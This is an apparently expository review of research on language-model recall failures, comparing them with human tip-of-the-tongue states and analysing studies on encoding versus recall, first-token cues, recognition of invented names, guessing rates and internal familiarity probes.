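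The models answered each question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The score for a question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

and a model passes the question if g is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

- A model **encodes** a fact if it passes at least one of two tests that include the original article text. In one, the model continues the article from just before the answer. In the other, a direct question replaces the last sentence.
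- A model **knows** a fact if it passes all four questions that come without the article. Two are direct and two are reverse, with different wording within each pair.

The models took the encoding tests without reasoning, meaning they couldn't write out intermediate thoughts before answering. This was to stop them from working out answers they hadn't stored. They answered the knowledge questions both with and without reasoning.

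The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts (26–34% in the paper's results section). With reasoning, that fell to 11–12%. By this measure, most of the facts these models couldn't recall were stored.

The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it is. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the article. It would count as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though recall was no harder than the encoding tests. A model's results on questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect must be smaller. Counting only direct questions reduces the problem, and GPT-5 still failed to recall 17% of the facts it had encoded, so some of the gap is real.

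The article text may also help a model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that should be hard to guess from the preceding text, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Recall was much worse for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 85% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63% of the rare ones. The transmission-deficit account similarly predicts that people get stuck more often on words they seldom use.

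In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but didn't know directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. Reasoning also made the models' answers more consistent, which counts against the explanation that it helps by producing more varied answers, one of which is more likely to be right. Each fact also takes only one step to recall, so there is little to work out. Calderon and colleagues therefore conclude that reasoning mainly helps models find facts they have stored. They acknowledge that a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it, which would account for some of the difference.

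They compare this to how people resolve a tip-of-the-tongue state by thinking of related ideas. People do this sometimes, but James and Burke point out that a word often comes to mind after they stop searching. The weak-link account attributes this to encountering the missing sounds by chance in conversation. A model has no equivalent of these encounters once it has given its answer.

### From the Boardwalk back to Oasis

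On direct questions, GPT-5 without reasoning recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 74% on reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. Researchers call this problem the reversal curse, after work by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who found that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B.

The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Nine models did better on reverse multiple-choice questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn the association in both directions but can't always recall it in reverse.

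Another explanation requires only a one-way association, from Oasis to the Boardwalk. Training teaches a model to predict each token from the ones before it, so an article about Oasis teaches it to predict "Boardwalk" from "Oasis". When a question mentions only the Boardwalk, the model may have no good way to retrieve the band. A multiple-choice question puts "Oasis" in the prompt, so the model can retrieve what it has stored about each band and choose the one that fits. In Gershman and colleagues' terms, "Oasis" is the key and the Boardwalk is part of the value. A key-value memory can only find a value from its key, and the list of options supplies that key.

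Calderon and colleagues didn't test the mechanism, so both explanations remain possible. Their results with reasoning fit the second explanation well. Reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. A model that reasons can propose several bands and check each one, which makes a reverse question more like a multiple-choice test.

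People also recognize answers that they can't recall. But if the second explanation is right, picking Oasis from a list doesn't show that a model could ever produce Oasis from the Boardwalk without the list. Questions about a familiar name usually run in the forward direction, so the direct questions are the better guide to how a model will answer them.

### Supplying the first token

The first sound of a word is an especially good cue for people trying to recall it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested an equivalent cue in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, using 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. When a model got a trivia question wrong, they put the first token of the right answer at the start of its reply and let it continue. They excluded one-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

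The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. It corrected 40–49% in 13 of the 16 models, and the other three were the least accurate. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. In Llama 3.1, for example, it corrected 46% of errors in the 8-billion-parameter version and 47% in the 70-billion-parameter version. The cue also raised accuracy in all seven languages of a multilingual test, though by less in languages such as Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

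A model's uncertainty is greatest at the first token of its answer. Once it has written that token, the rest often follows. In all 16 models, entropy at the first token predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.83. The cue also worked better when the model had ranked the right first token highly, correcting 66% of errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice but only 30% when it had ranked below the top thousand.

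Other ways of starting the answer didn't have this effect:

| What came first | Tested on | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The right first token | 16 models | +18 points on average |
| A random token | 16 models | −23 points on average |
| A plausible wrong first token | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | −7 to −15 points |
| "Given the question, my answer is:" | Llama 3.1 8B | −1 to +1 point |

A plausible wrong token also narrows the possible answers, but it made the models perform worse, so the gain depends on the token being right.

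### Does the first token give the answer away?

These controls don't rule out the simpler explanation that the right token is a hint. Sok and colleagues give the example of the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics. Someone who knows only that its name begins with "P" can guess Paris. The first token of an English answer also averages three or four letters, so it often reveals more than a first sound would. This makes the cue more like Kozlowski's rhymes than James and Burke's hidden sounds.

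Sok and colleagues tested this objection in several ways. They first counted how many answers in the data shared each first token. If the cue simply gave the answer away, it should help most when only one answer starts with that token. They focused on questions for which the correct first token wasn't among the model's own likely candidates, and compared the result with the cue to the best result the model could get by choosing among those candidates. For the two Llama 3.1 models, the cue's advantage was about 8 points when the first token was unique to one answer and 10–16 points when 2–20 answers shared it, but it nearly disappeared when more than 20 did. The models must therefore have used the question as well as the cue. But the drop beyond 20 answers also suggests that the cue helps partly by ruling out other answers.

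They then compared the cue with reasoning, which gives the model no hint. Each Llama model reasoned through every question 16 times, and the researchers counted an error as solved if any attempt was right. The cue corrected these shares of the errors:

| | Errors that reasoning solved | Errors that reasoning didn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 34% |

The difference resembles the one between tip-of-the-tongue and "don't know" responses, but it is much less clear-cut. James and Burke's cues did almost nothing after a "don't know" response, while the first token still corrected about three in ten of the errors that reasoning couldn't. Many of those corrections may have been guesses.

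Sok and colleagues also count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds in any of the 16 attempts, and they attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without any reasoning and required a model to be right more than half the time. A model can sometimes get an answer right by luck in 16 attempts, so some of the facts in the middle column may never have been stored.

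The most direct test compared right and wrong cues of equal plausibility. Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities. They cued each question with the first token of its own answer in one run and the first token of its partner's answer in another, so a question whose answer is Paris might be cued with "P" or with the "L" of London. They matched the two tokens by the probability the model gave each one before any cue. If the cue were only a hint, the model should continue from both tokens with equal confidence.

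Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about as often after the right cue (74% of questions) as after the wrong one (78%). But all four models in this test continued the right cue more confidently than the wrong one on 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This is good evidence that models have some knowledge of answers they don't produce, but not for most of the questions. If a model always preferred the right start when it had stored the answer, and otherwise preferred either start equally often, it would have stored between 20% and 33% of these answers (0.20 + 0.80/2 = 0.60 and 0.33 + 0.67/2 = 0.67). The true share could be higher if a model sometimes prefers the wrong start despite having stored the answer, or lower if the right answer merely fits the question better, as a French name fits a question about a French painter. These are the hardest questions, because the right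 start wasn't among the model's likely candidates. In about two-fifths of each Llama model's errors, the right start was among the candidates but the model produced another, so a recall failure is more plausible there.

### Objects that a model can describe but not name

Neither of these studies followed the tip-of-the-tongue procedure exactly, because the questions didn't always go from a description to a name. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested three small open models in that direction, using descriptions of 200 objects that didn't contain the objects' names.

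In the middle layers, the activations after the description were closer to those for the right name than to those for ten other names. On a scale where chance is 0.27 and 1 is perfect, the three models' highest scores were 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91. The models therefore had information about the name before they produced it.

The comparison with tip-of-the-tongue states depends on the objects that a model couldn't name, but whose descriptions it could pick out from four options. If the model had the meaning and lacked only the name, it should represent those descriptions as consistently as the descriptions of objects it could name. Cárdenas Piepereit checked this by comparing each model's activations for a description and for a paraphrase of it. The results were mixed:

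| Model | Matched pairs of objects | Consistency for objects it couldn't name |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 34 | No worse than for objects it could name |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | Worse, but further checks weakened the result |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 15 | Too few pairs to tell |

Another test supports the comparison less strongly. Copying the activations for a description into a different prompt made the right name more likely in all three models, but the effect was smaller for objects that the model had failed to name. This suggests the activations held some information about those names, but less than for the others. The result is consistent with either a weak link between meaning and name or a model that never learned the name very well.

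The study is weak evidence either way because it has few pairs and AI agents wrote the descriptions. Cárdenas Piepereit planned to give the models first letters as hints but didn't run that test, so the study provides no evidence that the models had parts of a missing name, as Brown and McNeill's students did.

### Which wrong answers are recall failures?

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the fact is stored. To show that it is, researchers have to find another context in which the model answers correctly. By that standard, most of the errors that the strongest models make on Wikipedia facts are recall failures. In GPT-5.2, recall failures account for more than 70% of the facts that the model couldn't produce even with reasoning, and the share is larger in stronger models. Very small models haven't stored most of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85%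 of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

These figures apply to facts on Wikipedia, which models are likely to have seen in training. Errors about people who appear in very few texts are more likely to come from missing facts, and for an invented person such as Michael Batkin there is no fact to recall. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Karpathy could come from a missing fact or from a failure to recall a stored one. Researchers could test this by giving the model an article about Karpathy that stops just before the title of a paper and checking whether it supplies the title.

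Fu and colleagues counted it as an illusion when a model judged that it could answer a question and then got it wrong. In some of these cases, the model may have judged correctly that the answer was stored, then failed to produce it. Hart allowed for this in people by testing their feeling of knowing against recognition instead of recall.

Even when the fact is stored, a model's recall failure differs from a tip-of-the-tongue state because a person in that state knows that the word is missing. William James wrote that the person immediately rejects wrong names suggested by others. Wrong words can also keep coming to mind. Burke and colleagues found in 1991 that when this happened, people took considerably longer to find the right word but kept looking.

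A model usually sticks with a wrong start. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B begin each answer with every letter and digit, then used the model's own scores to choose among the 36 results. At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64% of the questions, but choosing by score gave a right answer for only 52%, compared with 50% when the model answered normally. When the model's usual answer began with the wrong character, it continued from the right character more confidently than from most of the alternatives in 83% of cases, but more confidently than from its own wrong character in only 40%.

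The instructions explain some of this. Sok and colleagues told the models to give only the exact answer, while Brown and McNeill's students could leave the word blank. But they don't explain why the model was usually more confident in the start of its own wrong answer than in the start of the right one.

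## How current models answer about obscure and invented people

A model could have learned the answer to a trivia question about Oasis, but it should admit that it doesn't know when asked about someone who doesn't exist or about whom almost nothing has been written. Current models differ widely in how often they do this, and how much a model knows doesn't predict how often it does.

### Claiming to recognize an invented name

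*When the Text Is Silent* started with 995 people whose English Wikipedia articles were among the most viewed in the year to October 2026. For each person, the researchers created up to four control names. One kept the first name, one kept the surname, one differed from the real name by a single edit, and one was invented to suit the same region and gender. The researchers then gave each name by itself to three models, asked each model whether it knew of a specific real person with exactly that name, and instructed it not to guess.

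In the last two columns below, the famous names count as studied words in a recognition test and the invented names count as new words. The columns give d′, the separation between the two groups, and c, the criterion a name has to pass.

| Model | Famous names recognized | Invented names "recognized" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% | 3.2 | 1.1 |
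| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% | 3.1 | 0.8 |

All three models separated famous names from invented ones about equally well. They differed mainly in their criterion, meaning how readily they claimed to recognize a name. Claude made the fewest false claims but also missed famous people most often. These values are rough because calculating them requires assuming two bell curves of equal width, and because the hit rates are close to 100%.

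Some of the claims counted as false may be true. The researchers rejected a control name only if it belonged to someone with at least ten linked pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites, so an "invented" name could belong to a real but little-known athlete or academic. Parts of famous names don't seem to cause the false claims. Gemini claimed to know 11.0% of the names that combined a famous surname with a different first name, a smaller share than for wholly invented names.

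The prompt also had a field for a real person with a similar name. In that field, the models gave the right famous person for 66% (Claude) to 95% (Gemini) of the near-miss spellings, so they often identified a name as similar to a famous one but not the same.

Claiming to know a name doesn't always lead to false statements about the person. In another part of the study, the models labeled people's occupations from short texts that didn't mention any. One text said only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. The instructions were to use only the text, but Luna supplied the person's remembered occupation for 17.0% of the famous names. It never gave that occupation when the same text had an invented name. If Luna had been making up occupations for invented people, some should have matched by chance, since 382 of the 995 famous people work in film and television.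 The other two models never supplied a remembered occupation.

### Telling knowledge from fluent invention

A model's yes-or-no answer about whether it recognizes a person doesn't show whether it has any information about them. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) instead asked 36 models to describe 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities in about 150 words each, or reply "unknown". Each name came with a few words of context, such as a job and a field.

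Another model judged each description against a reference answer. It counted the entity as recognized only if the description contained at least one specific fact that was true of that entity, hard to guess, and not implied by the context. For a mathematics professor at MIT who works on differential equations, a paragraph about teaching and research in differential equations earns nothing. The judge could use its own knowledge to reject a statement, but it could credit only facts that it was able to verify. The resulting score, NameRank, is the share of models that recognize the entity:

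NameRank = (number of models that recognize the entity) / 36

On average, 40% of the 36 models recognized a given working researcher, and 12%, or about four models, recognized a given gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Thirty-one models, or 86%, recognized Andrej Karpathy. A model counts as recognizing someone if it gives one correct fact about them, so it can recognize Karpathy and still credit him with a paper he didn't write.

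Li and Shi also ran 45 invented entities through the same process. Invented people and tools scored about 0.01. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a model can guess something true about the topic from a descriptive title. These low scores are evidence that the judge seldom gives credit for made-up answers, but they don't show that models seldom make things up, because a refusal and a made-up life story both score zero.

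The replies about real entities give a better idea of how often models answer without knowing the subject. Of about 128,000 replies that weren't refusals, 34% contained no fact that the judge would credit. Some of these only repeated the context, while others were confident biographies of the wrong person or of an invented one. They are hard to detect by their content alone, because an invented biography of a computer scientist resembles a real one. Their similarity in meaning to the reference answer averaged 0.80, compared with 0.88 for replies that showed recognition.

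Refusals were most common for the least-known groups, but some models never refused and always produced a confident description.

In a separate test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saw pairs of names with their contexts and answered that they knew more about one, knew both equally well, or recognized neither. Across 684 pairs of an invented name and a name the model knew, the models chose the invented name or rated the two equal only once. When both names were invented, they answered that they recognized neither in 95–100% of cases. These results are better than those in *When the Text Is Silent*, but the models were different, and Li and Shi had checked that web searches found nobody with the invented names.

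A few pairs resemble the case of the man on the bus. In these, the model knew only the less famous name, meaning the one that fewer of the 36 models recognized. If models mistook fame for knowledge, they should have chosen the more famous name, but they did so in at most 9% of these pairs. They more often claimed too little, saying they recognized neither name in 35–64% of these pairs, compared with 10–20% when the name they knew was also the more famous one. Each model had only 14 to 69 such pairs, so the percentages are imprecise, but they give little support to the idea that fame alone makes a model claim to know a name.

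### How readily a model guesses

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, measures what models do when they can't answer correctly. Few of its questions need concern people, since it covers areas such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original version with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the firm later removed questions that had become too easy. It calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as

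incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other ten therefore has a rate of 100%, although only a tenth of its answers are false. The firm's results from autumn 2026 are far apart:

| Model and reasoning effort | Guessed when it couldn't answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
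| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

The models that guess most know more than some models that guess less. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

One can also work out how Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon compare. The firm publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If a is the share of correct answers and h is the hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers is h(1 − a), so

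net = a − h(1 − a), and a = (net + h)/(1 + h)

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 gives a = (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11 = 0.59, or about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 gives a = (0.48 + 0.50)/1.50 = 0.65, or about 65 right and 17 wrong. Claude gets more questions right but also makes more than three times as many errors, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The models must also differ in when they answer instead of declining.

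A model can have a low rate because it is cautious or because it judges well what it knows. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% but get nothing right. Comparing successive models helps to separate these explanations. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. If the newer model had only declined more questions at random, it would have lost some correct answers too. It may have become better at judging what it knows, or at acting on that judgment, although new knowledge could also have made up for answers lost to caution.

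Changing the instructions while keeping the model the same gives cleaner evidence that policy matters. *When the Text Is Silent* added a sentence to the occupation task that promised a bonus for every specific label. The gap between famous and invented names in how often Luna supplied the remembered occupation was 17.0 percentage points without the sentence and 29.3 with it. The gap was 25.7 points with a warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed, even though the accurate response was that the text didn't say. Nearly all of these labels were true of the famous person, so the experiment isn't about invented facts. But one added sentence made Luna answer more often, even though its knowledge hadn't changed.

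Training could have a similar effect on a larger scale. Artificial Analysis argues that tests which reward correct answers without penalizing wrong ones encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. On this view, a model may give a false birthplace for an obscure person because guessing has been rewarded, whether or not it recognizes the name.

### When the wrong scientist is the famous one

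Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that famous people attracted fewer wrong answers than lesser-known ones, the opposite of what would happen if models simply favored familiar names. They paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled one out. In their example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The models had to choose which of the two names matched the description.

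There were 2,925 questions, and the researchers tested four model families at two levels of reasoning each. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have benefited from Gemini's part in writing the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. The researchers also gave each scientist a fame score based on the page views, length and external links of the person's Wikipedia article. The models made errors at these rates:

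| Model | Wrong candidate more famous | Wrong candidate not more famous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

The other five combinations of model and reasoning level showed the same pattern. Questions were also easier when they included a very famous scientist. GPT-5.2's error rate at high reasoning was 5.1% when at least one candidate was in the top 1% for fame, and 10.9% otherwise.

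Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific associations between people and attributes such as awards, institutions or fields. The link between Einstein and relativity, for example, could be strong enough to override the word "not".

Hu and colleagues have good evidence that missing knowledge isn't the only problem. They also asked the models about each deciding fact separately, and for 61% of Claude's errors at low reasoning, it answered both of these separate questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, Claude's error rate fell from 23.9% to 0.2%. But this second result suggests that Claude could handle the "not" when given the facts. Its errors may have come from failing to recall the facts while comparing two people, rather than from a strong but misleading association. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the strength of the associations, so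 their explanation remains a hypothesis.

The fame result may also have a simpler explanation. The deciding fact always rules out the wrong candidate, and a model is more likely to know that fact if the wrong candidate is famous. This knowledge may have outweighed any pull of the familiar name. The result rules out a simple preference for famous names as the main source of these errors, but it leaves open whether a more familiar name causes more errors when the model knows equally little about both people. The models also had to pick one of two names, so they could neither answer that they didn't know nor make up a fact.

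### One wrong answer, several possible causes

A model that gives the wrong birthplace for a little-known chemist could write the same sentence for several different reasons. An internal sign that the name is known may have kept it from refusing. The model may have confused the chemist with someone else, or stored the right birthplace and failed to retrieve it. It may also have no internal sign of recognition and guess because its training rewarded guessing.

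Asking about thousands of names narrows the possibilities, but outsiders can't check how often each name appeared in the training data of most commercial models. Wikipedia page views are only a stand-in for that frequency, and they also reflect how many facts about the person were available to learn.

Even comparing answers about famous and invented names cannot show whether two models differ in their criterion or in the strength of their signals. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 20% rate of false claims could mean that it uses a lower criterion for familiarity than Claude does. It could equally mean that the two models use the same criterion, but every name, real or invented, produces a stronger signal in Gemini. Raising the signal for all names by 0.8 has the same effect on hits and false alarms as lowering the criterion by 0.8, so researchers have to measure the signal inside the model to distinguish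 the two explanations.

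## Measurements inside models: a sign of familiarity that does not track the facts

Outside researchers can't read the activations of most commercial models, so the most detailed measurements of a familiarity signal come from smaller open ones. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four models from the Polish Bielik family, ranging from 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters, about famous, obscure and invented names, and recorded their activations before they began to answer.

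The names cover athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain has 42 famous names (such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski), 42 real but obscure ones (such as lower-league athletes and small villages), and 42 invented ones in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". A typical question, in Polish, was "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka took the main measurements at the last token of the question, because a rare string of letters can produce unusual activations at the name regardless of what the model has learned about the person or place.

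### Concentrated and spread-out activity

Brzezinka started from the idea that retrieving a memory should strongly activate a few units in an MLP layer, while making something up should spread the activity over many. The inverse participation ratio measures how concentrated the activity is. Each unit's share of the activity is its squared activation divided by the sum of squared activations in the layer, and the ratio is the sum of the squared shares. Four units with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a ratio of 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, while four equal shares of 0.25 give 0.25. Dividing 1 by the ratio gives the effective number of active units, which is 1.9 for the uneven shares and 4 for the equal ones.

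The study also calculated the entropy of the shares, which is higher when the activity is more spread out. Neither measure learns from labeled examples, as a probe does, but Brzezinka did use the labels to choose the layer and the measure that worked best. For athletes, the results were:

| Model | AUROC, famous vs. invented (spread of activity) | AUROC, famous vs. invented (probe) | Famous athletes answered fully correctly |
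|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.99 | 10 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 19 of 42 |

In all four domains, the spread of activity separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95–1.00, even in the smallest model. The study reports the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so these scores show that the concentration of activity differs between the two kinds of name, but not that it is always higher for famous names.

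### Ruling out length, spelling and lucky layers

Invented names could differ from famous ones in ways unrelated to familiarity, most simply in length. The number of tokens alone separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.61–0.68, depending on how the model splits words. But for writers and musicians, token count did no better than chance, while the spread of activity still reached an AUROC of 0.95–0.98.

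Comparing famous with obscure athletes is a better test because all of those names are real. The AUROC for separating them was 0.97–1.00, so the oddness of invented names can't be the main explanation, though it may contribute. Obscure and invented athletes should be indistinguishable to a model whose training text mentioned neither, yet the AUROC for separating them was 0.70–0.82. Either the measurement partly reflects the invented spellings, or the models are slightly familiar with the obscure athletes.

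Searching dozens of layers for the best result will turn up a good one by luck. Brzezinka shuffled the "famous" and "invented" labels 10,000 times and repeated the search each time. The best AUROC was below about 0.71 in 95% of the shuffles, and no shuffle matched the real result. Choosing the layer with half of the names and testing it on the other half gave AUROCs of 0.93–0.97.

The wording of the question mattered more. A probe trained on one group of people worked almost perfectly on the others, but a probe trained on cities did much worse on people, with an AUROC as low as 0.64 for athletes. Questions about cities began with "What is", while questions about people began with "Who is". When Brzezinka asked about both cities and writers with "What do you know about", a probe trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly. With the same wording, a probe trained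 on cities and tested on writers had an AUROC of 0.98 in the smallest model but only 0.82 in the largest, so the wording doesn't fully explain why probes did worse across categories.

### Wrong biographies of familiar athletes

Brzezinka asked each model every question about an athlete five times, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers about famous athletes. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. When the small models failed, they had usually identified the athlete correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship title that Lewandowski never won.

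This standard is strict, because one bad answer out of five meant the athlete was not counted as correct, and some answers failed only because they hit the length limit. Under a more lenient rubric, the four models got 6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes fully correct. Larger models clearly got more athletes fully correct under either standard.

Familiarity and factual reliability could both reflect a single quantity, such as how much the model has learned about a person. Telling Lewandowski from an invented footballer takes much less knowledge than writing five correct sentences about him, so that quantity could be high enough for the first task and too low for the second. Brzezinka concludes that a single quantity can't underlie both, because familiarity is near its maximum in every model while reliability climbs. That doesn't follow, since an AUROC of 0.95 has little room to rise.

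The results within the famous group are more informative, because a signal that measured how much a model knew about an athlete should differ between the athletes the model described correctly and those it got wrong. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes on each side, the spread of activity gave an AUROC of 0.68–0.78. Searching over layers can produce an AUROC of about 0.7 by chance with 84 names, and these comparisons had only 42. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and its best result came from a comparison with only nine wrongly described athletes. There may be a weak signal of correctness, but the study doesn't establish one.

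Brzezinka also tried semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. In the three larger models, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78–0.87 across all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. Part of that score comes from telling unfamiliar names from familiar ones, so it isn't fair to compare it with the much lower results from the famous athletes alone.

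Of the Bielik models' 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, only two were refusals and one was a hedge. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B got the same instruction and refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Gemma's activations separated famous from invented names less well than Bielik's did, with an average AUROC of 0.91.

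Poor separation therefore doesn't explain why Bielik answers questions about people who don't exist. The model may have no link from the signal to a refusal, or every name may produce a signal strong enough for it to answer, which an AUROC can't show.

### Degrees of fame

Familiarity in people comes in degrees, and comparing a famous name such as Lewandowski with an invented one can't show whether a model's signal does too. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) therefore used 240 invented Polish names and 1,200 real ones, with the real names divided into ten groups by their page views on Polish Wikipedia. The study trained a probe on each of twelve models to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names, then checked whether the probe's score rose with page views among the real names. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the names fall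 in the same order by score as by page views, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

| Model family | Polish training | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | Built for Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Existing models trained further on Polish | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 (2 models) | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | Multilingual | about 0 to 0.11 |

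Model size doesn't explain the difference between families, since Qwen3's correlation stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Two before-and-after comparisons are better evidence that training on Polish text explains it. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in the PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built from that one.

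Training the probe on popular names partly builds popularity into its score. But the same procedure gave almost no correlation in Gemma-4 and Qwen3, so it can't have produced the whole effect. Spelling is a bigger concern when the probe separates real names from invented ones, because a classifier that saw only the letter sequences in the names reached 0.79, compared with 0.86–0.93 for the probe on the largest model of each family.

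The low correlations don't mean that Gemma-4 and Qwen3 have an all-or-none signal, because their training data may have included too little about most of these people for Polish page views to matter. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the probabilities that 22 models assigned to the words of various names, and found an average correlation of 0.70 with page views. Those probabilities measure how predictable a name is, which isn't the same as a probe score, but the correlation supports using page views as a rough stand-in for exposure.

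### Popularity as a common cause

Bielik's 11-billion-parameter model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least popular group of people and 68% for the most popular, and its familiarity score also rose with popularity. More is written about popular people, which gives a model more chances to learn both their names and the facts about them, so the familiarity score and accuracy could rise together without any direct connection.

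Brzezinka tested this by predicting errors from page views and domain, with and without the familiarity score. Adding the score improved the prediction for both Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001). This is some evidence that the score reflects more than popularity, but I would not rely on it heavily.

Page views are a noisy measure of exposure, so the familiarity score may just be a better measure of the same thing. Qwen3 got a majority of answers right for only 7 of 240 people, which leaves little to predict. In the printed results for Bielik, a filter based on popularity alone does better (0.606) than one based on the probe (0.662), although the study claims the opposite. These scores average the error rate among the answers a filter lets through, so lower is better.

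Models aren't always more accurate about more popular entities, either. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what models stated about entities at three levels of popularity. From the least to the most popular entities, the share of known facts that GPT-5.4 produced rose from 34% to 47%, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both shares rose.

Properties of the question can also inflate this kind of result. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a tiny separate model that saw only the question to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC was 0.67–0.83 across six sets of questions. It could succeed by learning, for example, that Llama does badly on certain subjects. On one set, a probe of Llama's own activations reached 0.89, only 0.06 more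 than the separate model. When the test questions came from new subjects, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.70 and the separate model's to 0.58. A probe's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a prediction from the question alone would be.

### False answers that resemble recall

In an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), "Chicago" is the correct completion of "Barack Obama studied in the city of". If a model also completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is wrong, but it uses the same strong link between Obama and the city. It has no such link when it gives "Portland" as the birthplace of the unknown Brenda Johnston.

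Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. To sort the false answers, they blocked attention from the name to the later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated" with the name, and otherwise as "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then tested how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers:

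| Method (Llama 3 8B) | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
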